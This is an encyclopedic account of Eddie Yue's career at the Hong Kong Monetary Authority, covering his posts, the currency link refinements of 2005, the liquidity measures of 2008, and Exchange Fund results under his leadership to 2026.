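# Eddie Yue's career at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority

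## From the civil service to Executive Director, 1986–2007

Eddie Yue Wai-man joined the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), Hong Kong's central banking institution and bank supervisor, in 1993, the year it opened, after seven years in the civil service. He became its Chief Executive on 1 October 2019, after Joseph Yam and Norman Chan, and still held the post in July 2026, when *Hong Kong must brace for AI bubble risk and quantum computer threat* (Lo, 2026) reported his advice to the city's banks.

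### The HKMA and its ranks

The government created the HKMA on 1 April 1993 by merging the office that managed the Exchange Fund, the government fund that backs the Hong Kong dollar, with the office that supervised banks. The government yearbook *Hong Kong 2005* gives the HKMA's aims as a stable currency, a safe banking system and an efficient financial system, particularly in payments and settlement.

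The HKMA is part of the government but can hire on terms that differ from the civil service's, and it charges its costs to the Exchange Fund. It answers to the Financial Secretary, the minister who controls the fund and appoints the HKMA's Chief Executive. The Chief Executive also holds the statutory office of Monetary Authority. According to the HKMA's 2004 annual report, the Monetary Authority manages the fund's investments under delegation from the Financial Secretary. The government sets the policy objectives, and the HKMA has autonomy in its methods and daily operations. The Exchange Fund Advisory Committee advises the Financial Secretary, and its sub-committees deal with matters such as senior appointments and the currency.

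Yue has held each of the HKMA's top five ranks. The staff numbers below come from *Professional and Support Services*, a chapter of the HKMA's annual report for 2001. The HKMA had 614 posts in total that year.

| Rank | Posts in 2001 | Yue at this rank from |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Executive | 1 | October 2019 |
| Deputy Chief Executive | 3 | September 2007 |
| Executive Director | 9 | mid-2001 |
| Division Head | 30 | 1994 |
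| Senior Manager | 71 | 1993 |

An Executive Director runs a department of several divisions, and a Deputy Chief Executive oversees several departments. The top of the structure has changed little. The HKMA's organisation chart for 31 March 2026, *組織架構* (2026), also has three Deputy Chief Executives.

### How the Linked Exchange Rate System works

Much of Yue's career has involved the Linked Exchange Rate System, which has tied the Hong Kong dollar to the US dollar since 1983. The central rate is HK$7.80 to US$1. The system is a currency board, meaning that foreign reserves fully back the monetary base, which grows or shrinks as money flows in or out. Since June 2005 the HKMA has promised, in what it calls Convertibility Undertakings, to buy US dollars from licensed banks at HK$7.75 and to sell them at HK$7.85.

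Suppose investors sell Hong Kong dollars until the market rate weakens to 7.85, and banks then ask the HKMA for US$1 billion. The HKMA sells them the US dollars for HK$7.85 billion, which it deducts from the balances that banks keep with it to settle payments with one another. The total of those balances, the Aggregate Balance, falls by the same amount. Banks have fewer Hong Kong dollars to lend each other, so interbank interest rates tend to rise. Higher rates make Hong Kong dollars more attractive to hold and more expensive to borrow and sell, which works against the original outflow.

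At HK$7.75 to the US dollar, the HKMA buys US dollars instead of selling them. For every US$1 billion it buys, it pays HK$7.75 billion, the Aggregate Balance rises by that amount, and interest rates tend to fall. This adjustment, which the Hong Kong Government describes as automatic, can stall when traders expect a large change in the exchange rate, as happened shortly before Yue took over the department concerned.

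### Four degrees

The Hong Kong Government's *Appointment of Chief Executive of Hong Kong Monetary Authority*, the press release of 25 July 2019, credits Yue with four degrees:

- a Bachelor of Business Administration from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK)
- a Bachelor of Laws from the University of London
- a Master of Science in Financial Economics from the University of London
- a Master of Business Administration from Harvard University

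It gives no dates, but CUHK's *Unexpected Turns in the Life That Made the HKMA's Chief Executive*, an alumni magazine interview from March 2021, has rough ones for all four degrees except the one in law. Yue entered the university to study biochemistry, switched to business and graduated in 1986. He took a master's degree in economics, almost certainly the London degree, after a posting in 1991 showed him how little he knew about finance. In 1995 he decided to take a break from the HKMA and then spent two years at Harvard. He probably finished there in 1997 or 1998, since he was back at work for the currency crisis of 1998.

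Yue spoke about Harvard again in 2026, on a programme of the public broadcaster Radio Television Hong Kong. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he said the HKMA's management had encouraged him to go and had promised to rehire him afterwards. He had considered the possible loss of seniority, but thought his management experience would protect his prospects. The promise suggests that he gave up his job rather than taking leave, although the official biographies show no break in his service. In the 2021 interview he said he had weighed other options before deciding to return to the HKMA, which is compatible with the later account because the promise did not oblige him to return. Both accounts are his own recollections, given more than twenty years later.

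### Administrative Officer, 1986–1993

Official biographies date the start of Yue's career to 1986, when he became an Administrative Officer, one of the senior generalists whom the government moves between policy posts. In the CUHK interview, he said he had earlier been a trainee manager at a British bank, where he worked for a time as a branch teller. He graduated and joined the government in the same year, so he can have worked at the bank for only a few months.

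Yue spent his first year and a half in government at the Kwun Tong District Office, when the government was clearing squatter housing in Cha Kwo Ling Village. He recalled one household that could not afford to leave and stayed after workers had removed the roof. He negotiated with the Housing Department until the family had temporary accommodation. The interview and the official biographies do not list his posts between about 1988 and 1991.

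Yue transferred to the Office of the Exchange Fund in 1991, according to The Standard's report on the alumni interview, and the interview itself confirms this. Official biographies omit the posting and go straight from the civil service to the HKMA. The accounts do not really conflict, because Yue was still an Administrative Officer and the Office was one of the two bodies that became the HKMA.

The date also fits his colleagues' careers. The HKMA's *Chief Executive’s Committee*, a set of staff biographies in the 2001 annual report, shows that Yam became director of the office in 1991. Norman Chan and James Lau, who had both started as Administrative Officers, took senior posts there in the same year. Yue's entry, unlike theirs, does not mention the office, perhaps because he was more junior. His 1991 posting is therefore credible, though it rests on his own word. It means he was working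 in Yam's office two years before the HKMA existed.

### Divisions and the Chief Executive's office, 1993–2001

Yue joined the HKMA as a Senior Manager in 1993 and became a Division Head a year later. According to the HKMA's announcement of 30 March 2007, which has the fullest official list of his early work, he worked in Monetary Management, External Relations and Banking Development, and served as Administrative Assistant to the Chief Executive.

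The list has no dates or job descriptions, but the 2001 annual report describes similar work at department level. Monetary management was grouped with market infrastructure and included monetary operations. External work involved multilateral agencies, cooperation among central banks and relations with mainland China. Banking development covered banking reform, licensing and specialised supervision, for example of e-banking. The divisions of the 1990s may have split the work differently.

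Yue told the alumni magazine that he came back from Harvard as Yam's assistant. The HKMA's *Organisation Chart* (2001) shows him in that job on 7 May 2001, outside the departments and beside the Chief Executive. If he held it without a break, he must have done his work in all three areas in the few years before Harvard.

As Yam's assistant, Yue saw the 1998 crisis up close. Speculators were selling the Hong Kong dollar heavily, and the government used the Exchange Fund to buy about HK$120 billion of Hong Kong shares. Yue remembered Yam staying calm throughout the last day of the operation, and quoted Yam's saying, "Urgent matters should be dealt with slowly." He described what he learned by watching and did not claim to have made any of the decisions.

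### Executive Director (Corporate Services), 2001–2004

Official biographies date Yue's promotion to Executive Director to June 2001, but Central Banking's trade report *Senior appointment at HKMA* gives 1 July as the day he took over. The organisation charts are consistent with both dates. He was still Yam's assistant on 7 May, and the HKMA's *Organisation Chart* (2001) for 3 July lists him as head of Corporate Services.

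Yue replaced Raymond Li, who left to run a new Banking Development Department as part of a reorganisation. The official biographies date both men's appointments to June, but the HKMA did not set up Li's department until July. The most likely explanation is that the Financial Secretary approved both appointments in June and the two men changed jobs on 1 July.

The new post involved running the organisation rather than monetary policy. Yue was responsible for corporate development, human resources, administration, finance, information technology and training. The HKMA's report on 2001 shows the kind of work involved, though it covers the whole year and Yue arrived halfway through. A staffing review found 31 posts to cut, 5 per cent of the total. Another review led to a new appraisal system in which managers would rate staff against one another. The HKMA also agreed to buy 12 office floors and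 two auditorium floors in Two International Finance Centre. After the attacks of 11 September, it revised its contingency plans and ran two extra drills of its computer back-up systems.

A training division set up in April 2001, shortly before Yue took over, taught the HKMA's own staff and bank supervisors from the People's Bank of China, the mainland's central bank. Sixty of these supervisors attended two-month courses in Hong Kong that year.

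### Monetary Management and Infrastructure, 2004–2007

On 1 July 2004 Yue moved to the department responsible for the currency link. HKMA (2004) announced the change on 3 June as part of a larger reshuffle. James Lau, the department's previous head, left to run the Hong Kong Mortgage Corporation. Peter Pang moved from that corporation to become Deputy Chief Executive for monetary management, financial infrastructure and research, a post vacant since January 2003. Pang was therefore Yue's superior when the HKMA changed the currency link system in May 2005.

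Yue also replaced Lau on the Risk Management Committee of HKEx, the company that operates Hong Kong's stock exchange. HKEx announced that he would serve for one year from 1 July 2004, the same day he took over Lau's job at the HKMA, which suggests that the committee seat went with the job.

The infrastructure half of the post covered the systems through which banks pay one another. According to the HKMA's *Annual Report 2004*, Hong Kong's large-value payment systems began operating on typhoon and rainstorm days in October 2004. A broader review followed in the first half of 2005. *Financial and Monetary Affairs*, a chapter of that year's government yearbook, describes the aim as making Hong Kong a regional centre for payment and settlement. The projects included a settlement system for the renminbi, the mainland's currency, and a link between Malaysia's ringgit payment system and Hong Kong's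 US dollar one.

### The changes of May 2005

Before May 2005 the HKMA had promised to sell US dollars at 7.80 if the Hong Kong dollar weakened, but it had set no limit on how far the currency could strengthen. The previous year's edition of *Financial and Monetary Affairs* defends this as "constructive ambiguity". Speculators who bet against the Hong Kong dollar lose money if it rises, and without a known limit they could not work out how much they might lose.

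From late 2003 the opposite problem arose. Investors who expected China to let the renminbi rise bought Hong Kong dollars as a substitute. The inflow pushed Hong Kong interest rates below US rates for more than 18 months. Such a gap should close by itself, because traders can borrow cheaply in Hong Kong dollars, convert the money and lend it at the higher US rate. The HKMA's *Refinements to the Operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2005), a slide presentation for legislators, explains that too few did so because a rise in the Hong Kong dollar could quickly wipe out the profit.

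If US rates are one percentage point higher than Hong Kong rates, a trader who borrows HK$7.80 for a year and buys US$1 earns about 1 per cent. A rise in the Hong Kong dollar to roughly 7.72 cancels that gain. If the HKMA guarantees to buy US dollars at 7.75, the loss on the currency cannot exceed five cents, or about 0.64 per cent, so the trade is still profitable.

The Currency Board Sub-Committee of the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee discussed the matter on 13 May 2005. The HKMA's *Record of Discussion of the Meeting of the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee* (2005) shows members weighing the distance between the two rates. Too wide a band would let the exchange rate swing too much, and too narrow a band would take foreign exchange business away from the market. They favoured equal distances on either side of 7.80, with a gradual move on the weak side to avoid alarming the market. After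 consulting the full committee, the Financial Secretary, Henry Tang, agreed to three changes, which the HKMA's *Refinements to the Operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2005) announced on 18 May:

- The HKMA would buy US dollars from licensed banks at 7.75, with immediate effect.
- The rate at which it sold US dollars would move from 7.80 to 7.85, by one cent every Monday from 23 May to 20 June.
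- Between the two rates, in what it called the Convertibility Zone, the HKMA could trade at its own initiative, for example to remove market anomalies, as long as it kept to currency board rules.

The market reacted the same day. The HKMA's *Operation of monetary policy* (2005), an article by Yue's department, reports that the Hong Kong dollar stopped rising and that banks used the weak-side undertaking. The HKMA bought HK$3.12 billion for US$400 million, at a rate of 7.80. The Aggregate Balance fell from HK$3.83 billion to HK$714 million by 20 May. Hong Kong interest rates then rose close to US levels, as expected under the mechanism.

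The favourable assessments came mostly from the HKMA and its advisers, but the movement in market interest rates supports them. In *The second anniversary of the three refinements*, Yam (2007) was satisfied with the results but wrote that, after two years, it remained to be seen how the exchange rate would behave close to 7.85.

### Yue's part in the changes

Yue headed the department responsible for monetary management throughout, so he probably worked on the changes, but the documents of the time do not show what he contributed. The published record of the 13 May meeting does not name the speakers or the writer of the paper discussed, and the announcement quotes only Tang and Yam.

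The Legislative Council's *Panel on Financial Affairs Minutes of meeting* (2005) lists Yue among the officials who accompanied Tang to a briefing on the economy on 6 June. Tang told legislators that the gap between Hong Kong and US interest rates had narrowed since the changes. The minutes record no remarks by Yue. Two years later, Yam praised the staff in charge of market operations for keeping in close contact with traders. He named no one, but the praise probably covered Yue's department.

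The strongest claim about Yue's role appears in the Hong Kong Government's 2019 biography, which credits him with "an instrumental role" in enhancing the Linked Exchange Rate System but does not specify the changes. The credit is in a paragraph about his years as Deputy Chief Executive, which would exclude the 2005 changes. However, the same sentence says he tackled "the two financial crises", which the alumni interview identifies as those of 1998 and 2008, and he became Deputy Chief Executive well after the first. The paragraph therefore covers more of his career than its opening suggests, and the credit could plausibly refer to the 2005 changes, though this is not certain.

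Yue ran the department until the end of August 2007. For most of that time he reported to Y. K. Choi, who had taken over monetary management from Pang in June 2005. Yue succeeded Choi as Deputy Chief Executive on 1 September 2007.

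## Deputy Chief Executive, 2007–2019

Yue's promotion followed the retirement of William Ryback, who had been the Deputy Chief Executive for the banking system since 2003 and was to leave on 31 August 2007. On 30 March that year, the HKMA announced that Choi would take over banking on 1 September and that Yue would take over Choi's portfolio of monetary management, financial infrastructure, reserves management, and strategy and risk. The Financial Secretary approved both moves on the advice of the Governance Sub-Committee, the part of the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee that deals with senior HKMA posts.

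Yue already ran two of the four areas in his new role. The large addition was reserves management, the investment of the Exchange Fund. This set of duties was only two years old. According to *YK Choi named HKMA deputy chief executive* (2005), a government Information Services Department notice, the HKMA had reorganised deputy chief executives' duties when Choi became one in June 2005. Choi had worked in bank supervision for most of his career, since 1974.

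Edmond Lau, the Executive Director for strategy and risk, took over Yue's old job. In August, the HKMA said Lau would also keep his existing duties for the time being (HKMA, 2007), so he began as department head for three of Yue's four areas, all except reserves management.

With the promotion, Yue took on two posts outside the HKMA. He became chairman of the Executive Board of the Treasury Markets Association, a professional body for Hong Kong's currency and money markets, and an Executive Director of the Hong Kong Mortgage Corporation, which buys mortgage loans from banks and insures mortgages. The second title meant a seat on the company's board and was unrelated to the HKMA rank of the same name. According to *Eddie Yue to head treasury markets body* (2007), another Information Services Department notice, Choi gave up both posts because his HKMA duties were changing, so the posts evidently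 went with the portfolio.

### Changes to the portfolio

Yue stayed at this rank for twelve years, but only reserves management was his throughout.

| Date | Yue's areas |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Monetary management, financial infrastructure, reserves management, strategy and risk |
| 2008 annual report | Monetary management, financial infrastructure, reserves management |
| 1 January 2013 | External affairs, reserves management, corporate services |
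| 1 January 2014 | External affairs, reserves management, corporate services, risk management and compliance |
| 1 January 2015 | External affairs, reserves management |
| February 2016 | External affairs, reserves management, research |
| July 2019 | External affairs, reserves management, research, financial market development |

The first change to Yue's duties was small. The HKMA's annual report for 2008 no longer listed strategy and risk among them, but it described Lau's job as monetary management plus strategic responses to changes in financial markets, so the work had probably stayed under Yue with a different label. Financial infrastructure had become a separate department, headed by Esmond Lee from February 2008.

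A larger change came between that report and the organisation chart of 1 January 2013 in the HKMA's annual report (HKMA, 2013). In 2008 Peter Pang was in charge of external affairs, corporate services and research. By January 2013 Pang had monetary management and financial infrastructure, and Yue had external affairs and corporate services. Yue had therefore handed over the department that ran the Linked Exchange Rate System and taken on relations with international bodies, other central banks and the mainland, along with the administrative work he had run from 2001 to 2004.

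He kept the administrative work only briefly. The HKMA (2014) chart adds a risk and compliance division under him, but the HKMA (2015) chart shows him with only the external and reserves management departments.

The HKMA's *Reshuffling of Management Duties in the Hong Kong Monetary Authority* (2016) announced on 25 February that Pang would retire the next day and that Howard Lee would succeed him. Central Banking's *Peter Pang retires as HKMA deputy* reported that Lee took over monetary management and infrastructure, while research went to Yue. Lee was then a Senior Executive Director and, according to the HKMA, did not become a Deputy Chief Executive until 1 January 2018. Pang's retirement left Yue as the longest-serving Deputy Chief Executive, since Arthur Yuen, who had replaced Choi, had held the rank only since 2010.

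It is harder to date when Yue took over market development. The market development division was still under Pang in January 2015. In *Remarks by Norman Chan, Chief Executive of the HKMA at media session* (25 July 2019), Chan included financial market development among the areas Yue had supervised "in recent years". The division may have moved to Yue in the 2016 reshuffle.

The Hong Kong Government published a longer list on the same day, which also included monetary stability, financial infrastructure and work for the Mortgage Corporation. That list covers all twelve years, and Yue never held all the responsibilities on it at once.

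### The liquidity measures of 2008

Yue had been in the post for a year when the US investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in mid-September 2008. Banks in Hong Kong began to doubt one another's credit and hold on to cash, and lending between them almost stopped. *Briefing on the work of the HKMA* (Yam, 2008), presented to legislators on 21 November, describes the response.

The HKMA began by adding money to the whole banking system. From 18 September it bought US dollars inside the Convertibility Zone, as the changes of May 2005 allowed. By 20 November these purchases had reached US$3.2 billion and added HK$24.8 billion to the banks' balances. The HKMA had to buy another US$7.1 billion at the 7.75 limit, which added HK$54.8 billion, because the Hong Kong dollar was strong. Investors who had borrowed Hong Kong dollars to earn higher rates elsewhere were closing those trades, and companies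 were bringing money home. Yam expected the Aggregate Balance to reach HK$84.3 billion on 24 November, compared with the previous record of about HK$55 billion in 2004.

This did not help every bank, because those with spare cash were still reluctant to lend it. On 30 September HKMA (2008) therefore announced five temporary measures for individual banks, to run from 2 October until the end of March 2009. Three of them concerned the Discount Window, where banks could normally borrow Hong Kong dollars overnight against Exchange Fund paper, the debt securities issued for the fund. A technical note, HKMA's *Provision of Liquidity Assistance to Licensed Banks in Hong Kong*, gave the detailed terms:

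- Banks could also offer US Treasury securities as collateral at the Discount Window.
- They could borrow there for one or three months, at 0.25 percentage points above the Base Rate, the price of an overnight loan.
- They no longer paid a 5 per cent penalty over the Base Rate when they borrowed against more than half of their Exchange Fund paper.
- The HKMA would provide Hong Kong dollars in exchange for US dollars for up to three months, in foreign exchange swaps.
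- It would lend to individual banks for up to one month against other collateral of acceptable quality.

A swap suited a bank that had US dollars but too few Hong Kong dollars. The bank exchanged its US dollars for Hong Kong dollars and agreed to reverse the trade on a set date. When the HKMA lent against securities, it protected itself by deducting 2 per cent of their value for each year they had left to run, so a bank with HK$100 million of Treasuries due in five years could borrow about HK$90 million.

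On 8 October the HKMA also changed how it set the Base Rate. The rate had been the higher of the US Federal Reserve's target rate plus 1.5 percentage points and an average of recent interbank rates in Hong Kong, so a jump in interbank rates could also make the HKMA's own loans more expensive. From 9 October the Base Rate was the US target plus 0.5 points, regardless of interbank rates.

Loans of more than a month remained scarce. On 6 November the HKMA's *Refinements to the measures for providing liquidity assistance to licensed banks* (2008) extended the term of loans under the fifth measure from one month to three. It also allowed the HKMA to charge less than the interbank rate, on the grounds that collateral made these loans safer than ordinary lending between banks.

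Banks made limited use of the measures. Yam put the amount outstanding in late November at about HK$6.2 billion, down from a peak of HK$11.4 billion. The main users were foreign banks' branches without local deposits, along with some local banks. The HKMA (2009) reported, when announcing the end of the scheme on 26 March, that banks had mostly used the swaps and the collateralised loans, and it kept both in its regular operations. The Discount Window went back to overnight loans against Exchange Fund paper. The HKMA restored interbank rates to the Base Rate formula but kept the smaller 0.5-point margin.

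The HKMA judged that the five measures had relieved stress in the interbank market. That is plausible, and interbank rates were already easing by early November, but the effect of the measures is hard to separate from other factors. By 20 November the HKMA had added about seven times as much money through the currency market as it had lent under the scheme at its peak. It had also cut the Base Rate and announced a full guarantee of bank deposits. Yam told legislators that even then, longer-term interbank rates were slow to fall.

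### Yue's part in the crisis response

Monetary management was Yue's area in 2008, so he was very probably involved in both the currency operations and the lending measures, but the public statements at the time came from Yam or an unnamed spokesperson. The HKMA's 2009 annual report also lists Yue as a member of the Currency Board Sub-Committee, which oversees the operation of the currency link.

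Yue attended Yam's November briefing as "Deputy Chief Executive (Monetary)", according to the Legislative Council's *Minutes of meeting held on Friday, 21 November 2008* (2008). Yam gave the presentation, and he, Choi and Pang answered legislators' questions about small-business loans, mortgages and bank regulation. Pang, who had run the Mortgage Corporation until 2004, explained its insurance scheme, although Yue sat on the corporation's board.

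The clearest praise for Yue came eleven years later, in July 2019, when Chan said that Yue had helped the HKMA make "timely and effective responses" to the crisis. Chan named no measure, and he was probably not working at the HKMA during the crisis. According to *Mr Norman T L Chan, SBS, JP*, a profile from Hong Kong's trade promotion body, HKTDC, Chan's time as Deputy Chief Executive ended in 2005 and he became Chief Executive on 1 October 2009.

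Yam, who led the response, gave Choi much of the credit for the banks' robust condition when the HKMA announced Choi's retirement in August 2009 (HKMA, 2009). Retirement tributes tend to be generous, and Yam was talking about the soundness of banks, which was Choi's job, rather than the supply of cash. His tribute does not count against Yue, but several senior officials shared the work of 2008.

### The Exchange Fund and the Long-Term Growth Portfolio

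Yue was also responsible for the Exchange Fund's investments during the crisis, and Francis Chu managed them as Executive Director. The fund lost HK$83.3 billion in the first nine months of 2008, a return of minus 5.8 per cent. Hong Kong shares left over from the government's 1998 intervention accounted for HK$56.9 billion of the loss, and the HKMA had undertaken not to sell them. Without those shares the return was minus 1.9 per cent. Yam took the result as support for the fund's conservative strategy.

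The fund's long-term return still mattered, partly because the government's budget depended on it. Each year the fund paid the government a fee at a rate equal to its average return over the previous six years, so a run of poor returns would reduce later payments. The rate for 2008 was 9.4 per cent, and the fee came to more than HK$40 billion despite that year's losses.

The Long-Term Growth Portfolio was an attempt to earn more over long periods. It invests in private equity (stakes in companies outside the stock market) and real estate, where investors tie up their money for years in the hope of higher returns. The Exchange Fund can invest only part of its money this way because it must always have enough assets that it can sell quickly to defend the Hong Kong dollar.

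In its 2019 biography of Yue, the Hong Kong Government credits him with diversifying the Exchange Fund "over the past decade" by introducing this portfolio. His posts support the claim well, because he was in charge of reserves management throughout that decade. When the government announced his promotion, Central Banking's *HKMA appoints central bank veteran as new chief executive* described him as in charge of reserve management, and South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong to promote monetary authority veteran Eddie Yue* described him as responsible for investing the fund.

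"Introducing" the Long-Term Growth Portfolio could mean that Yue proposed it or that he built it after others had decided on it. As a deputy, he could not have created it on his own authority. The South China Morning Post also reported record earnings of HK$170.8 billion for the Exchange Fund in the first half of 2019, but that figure covers the whole fund over only six months, so it is poor evidence of how well the portfolio had done.

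### Renminbi business, market access and green finance

The government's biography also credits Yue with steering and promoting three policies, but does not describe what he did for any of them.

Renminbi business means banking in the mainland's currency outside the mainland, such as taking deposits and making payments. According to the HKTDC profile, Norman Chan steered the introduction of renminbi banking services in Hong Kong before he left the HKMA in 2005. Yue's department worked on a renminbi settlement system in 2005, before his promotion.

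Yue's link to the policy as Deputy Chief Executive was through the External department. Carmen Chu ran that department from April 2010 to September 2014, and the HKMA describes developing renminbi business as one of her main areas of work. She was reporting to Yue by January 2013. finews.asia's *HKMA Appoints New Deputy Chief* lists offshore renminbi business among the duties of Darryl Chan, who became head of the department in August 2019, so the department still handled this work at the end of Yue's term. The government's claim is therefore credible for at least the second half of his time in the post.

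Mutual market access lets investors in Hong Kong and on the mainland buy securities in each other's markets. Under Stock Connect, which opened in 2014, an investor in Hong Kong orders Shanghai shares through a local broker, and the Hong Kong exchange passes the order on. Mainland investors can buy Hong Kong shares in the same way. Bond Connect opened in 2017, at first only for overseas investors buying mainland bonds through Hong Kong.

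Yue oversaw mainland affairs when Stock Connect opened, but Pang still oversaw the Market Development division. Yue may have had a larger part in Bond Connect, because he took over market development sometime between January 2015 and July 2019. Besides the HKMA, both schemes needed the exchanges or trading platforms and the regulators on each side.

Green finance, which raises money for environmental projects through products such as green bonds, is the hardest of the three to connect to a particular post. The HKMA's charts for 2013 to 2015 show no division of that name. The work would fit most naturally under market development. If it was there, Yue probably took it on later in his term.

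The HKMA does not mention any of the three policies in its current biography of Yue. It credits him with steering "major policies and initiatives" in reserves management, research, external affairs and market development, the same four areas that Norman Chan listed in July 2019.

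## Chief Executive since October 2019

Norman Chan retired as Chief Executive at the end of September 2019. Yue took over on 1 October, during the street protests that had begun in June. He was 54 and had worked at the HKMA for 26 years.

### Two appointments

The Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, announced Yue's appointment on 25 July. Chan had chaired the Selection Panel, whose other members were the businessman Victor Fung, the economist Lawrence Lau, the former Hong Kong Jockey Club chairman Brian Stevenson and Joseph Yam. Yue had been Yam's assistant in the 1990s. The announcement names no other candidates.

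In reasons published by the Hong Kong Government, Chan mainly cited Yue's experience. He said Yue had seen the HKMA develop since its creation, had dealt with financial crises, and understood the banking and monetary system as well as overseas and mainland markets. Chan also cited Yue's record in reserves management and market development, and called him "the person best suited for this position".

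Chan reappointed him on 26 July 2024. The Hong Kong Government's *FS announces reappointment of Chief Executive of Hong Kong Monetary Authority* gives the new terms but does not mention a selection panel.

| | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2024 | 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2029 |
| Fixed annual pay at the start | HK$7 million | About HK$7.4 million |
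| Maximum annual performance pay | HK$2.3 million | HK$2.3 million |
| Maximum total at the start | HK$9.3 million | About HK$9.7 million |

Yue's fixed pay can rise each April by no more than the previous year's inflation. His starting fixed pay for the second term is less than 6 per cent higher than for the first. The limit on his performance pay stays the same for all ten years, so inflation reduces its real value.

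The Financial Secretary decides the performance pay after consulting the Governance Sub-Committee, which also monitors the HKMA's performance. The sub-committee's members come from outside the HKMA, according to HKMA's *Advisory Committees* (2026). Yue chairs three of the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee's other four sub-committees, which cover the currency board, investment, and financial infrastructure and market development. Two members of the 2019 panel also serve on these sub-committees, Fung on governance and Lau on the currency board under Yue. Some of the people who assess Yue have worked with him for years, although none are his staff.

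### The unrest and the pandemic

Yue made his first large decision as Monetary Authority on 14 October 2019, two weeks after taking office, when he cut the countercyclical capital buffer from 2.5 to 2 per cent of banks' risk-weighted assets. The buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can use in bad ones. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, he cut it again to 1 per cent. Together the cuts freed HK$1.50 of capital for every HK$100 of risk-weighted assets, which banks could use to absorb losses or support new loans, although the cuts could not force them to lend.

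The HKMA and the banks set up the Pre-approved Principal Payment Holiday Scheme in May 2020 for smaller companies already in debt. Borrowers paid only the interest and put off repaying the principal. By the HKMA's briefing to legislators on 3 May 2021, the scheme had been extended repeatedly and was due to run until that October. The chairman of the legislative panel, Jeffrey Lam, wanted it to last longer. Yue said the HKMA would consult the banks in July or August and weigh borrowers' need for flexibility against the quality of the banks' loans, but he did not promise an extension. His deputy Arthur Yuen added that companies joining near the deadline would still get six months before repayments resumed. The scheme continued into 2023.

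Another legislator asked whether money was leaving Hong Kong. Yue said the HKMA saw no net outflow, citing the strong Hong Kong dollar and continued growth in deposits. Both were reasonable evidence for the system as a whole, although total deposits can grow while some groups of customers move their money abroad.

As travel restrictions eased, the HKMA also tried to bring foreign financiers back. In November 2022 it held the first Global Financial Leaders' Investment Summit, a meeting for the heads of international banks and investment firms, and repeated it in each of the next three years. Their attendance was a sign that these firms still wanted business in Hong Kong, but it is weak evidence of how much they later invested there.

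### The currency link under pressure

The first long test of the Linked Exchange Rate System under Yue came when US interest rates rose in 2022. Hong Kong rates rose more slowly, so traders sold Hong Kong dollars for US ones. The Hong Kong dollar fell to its limit of 7.85 per US dollar in May. By November the HKMA had bought about HK$242 billion, and it bought roughly HK$50 billion more between February and May 2023. The Aggregate Balance shrank from about HK$338 billion to about HK$45 billion, and local rates rose towards US ones.

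In 2025 the Hong Kong dollar came under pressure from both directions within a few months. In early May, strong demand pushed it to 7.75 to the US dollar, and the HKMA sold HK$129.4 billion in four operations. This left the banks with so much cash that the one-month interbank rate fell from about 4 per cent to below 1 per cent. Borrowing Hong Kong dollars to buy US ones became profitable again, and by late June the exchange rate was at 7.85. By August the HKMA had bought back about HK$120 billion, almost all of what it had sold.

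The system held each time, but the size of these operations is a poor measure of Yue's skill, because the HKMA must trade on demand at both limits. He could decide whether to trade inside the band and whether to propose changes to the system, and he kept the design he had inherited. Companies and homeowners bore part of the cost. Interest rates reached a 13-year high of 5.75 per cent in his first term, Yiu reported in *Eddie Yue gets 2nd HKMA term*, while the local economy was still weak from the protests and the pandemic.

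### Exchange Fund results

At the May 2021 briefing, Yue warned that inflation might force the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates or buy fewer bonds, which could cause sharp falls in asset prices. He told legislators that the Exchange Fund could hold fewer bonds, or bonds that mature sooner, which lose less value when rates rise.

The falls came the following year. HKMA's *Exchange Fund Position at end-December 2022* (2023) put the investment loss at HK$202.4 billion:

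- HK$80.7 billion on shares, of which Hong Kong shares accounted for HK$19.5 billion
- HK$53.3 billion on bonds
- HK$40.1 billion on foreign currencies, which weakened against the Hong Kong dollar
- HK$28.3 billion on other investments

The South China Morning Post reported that the loss was the largest on record and only the third since the HKMA began disclosing annual results in 2000. At 4.5 per cent, it was smaller in percentage terms than the 5.6 per cent loss of 2008. The fund's total assets fell by much more, HK$559.1 billion, partly because the HKMA had spent US dollars to support the Hong Kong dollar.

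Yue argued that the loss was small beside those of major market indices and mixed-asset funds, and that this showed the defensive measures had worked. Global bonds had fallen by 16.2 per cent and global shares by 19.8 per cent. The comparison is biased in the fund's favour because the fund must keep a large part of its money in safe US dollar assets to back the currency. That part, the Backing Portfolio, lost 0.4 per cent. The Investment Portfolio, which holds most of the fund's listed shares and longer-term bonds, is a fairer test. It lost 8.6 per cent, still much less than either index, which gives Yue's claim some support.

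The audited returns for his six full years as Chief Executive come from the *Reserves Management* chapter of the HKMA's annual report for 2025. They exclude the fund's strategic stake in HKEx.

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 4.1% | −4.5% | 5.5% | 5.2% | 8.0% |

These returns average about 3.9 per cent a year, compared with 4.6 per cent since 1994. The lower figure does not necessarily reflect badly on Yue, because the 1990s included several years of returns above 10 per cent and nearly every kind of asset did badly in 2022.

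The Exchange Fund earned a record HK$337.4 billion in 2025, and its 8 per cent return was the best since 2007. When the HKMA published its first estimate in January, in *Exchange Fund Position at end-December 2025* (2026), Yue warned that the favourable conditions "may not last for a long time". He noted that all the main components had made money in only two other years of the past 15.

In early 2026, according to TVB News' *Hong Kong Exchange Fund posts highest-ever income in 2025*, a questioner at a panel discussion asked Yue whether more of the Exchange Fund's income could go to the public purse. He replied that there was a standing formula, and that the Financial Secretary would decide on any larger payment, provided it did not harm Hong Kong's stability.

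The formula sets the rate at a six-year average of returns, with the yield on three-year government bonds as a minimum, and can produce odd results. The fund paid HK$35 billion on the Fiscal Reserves, the government's savings, in 2022, a year of heavy losses, but HK$16.5 billion in 2025, its record year. Both figures exclude the Future Fund, a part of the reserves with its own rate. The payment fell partly because the rate dropped from 5.6 to 4.4 per cent, but more because the government had less money in the fund. The payments imply an average balance of about HK$625 billion in 2022 and HK$375 billion in 2025.

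The Exchange Fund's returns have weakened in 2026. Income for the first half was HK$134.7 billion, 37.1 per cent less than a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Exchange Fund posts 1347b income in first half* (2026). In the third quarter the fund made HK$18.6 billion. The nine-month total of HK$171.9 billion includes second-quarter gains on other investments that were not yet known when the half-year figures were published.

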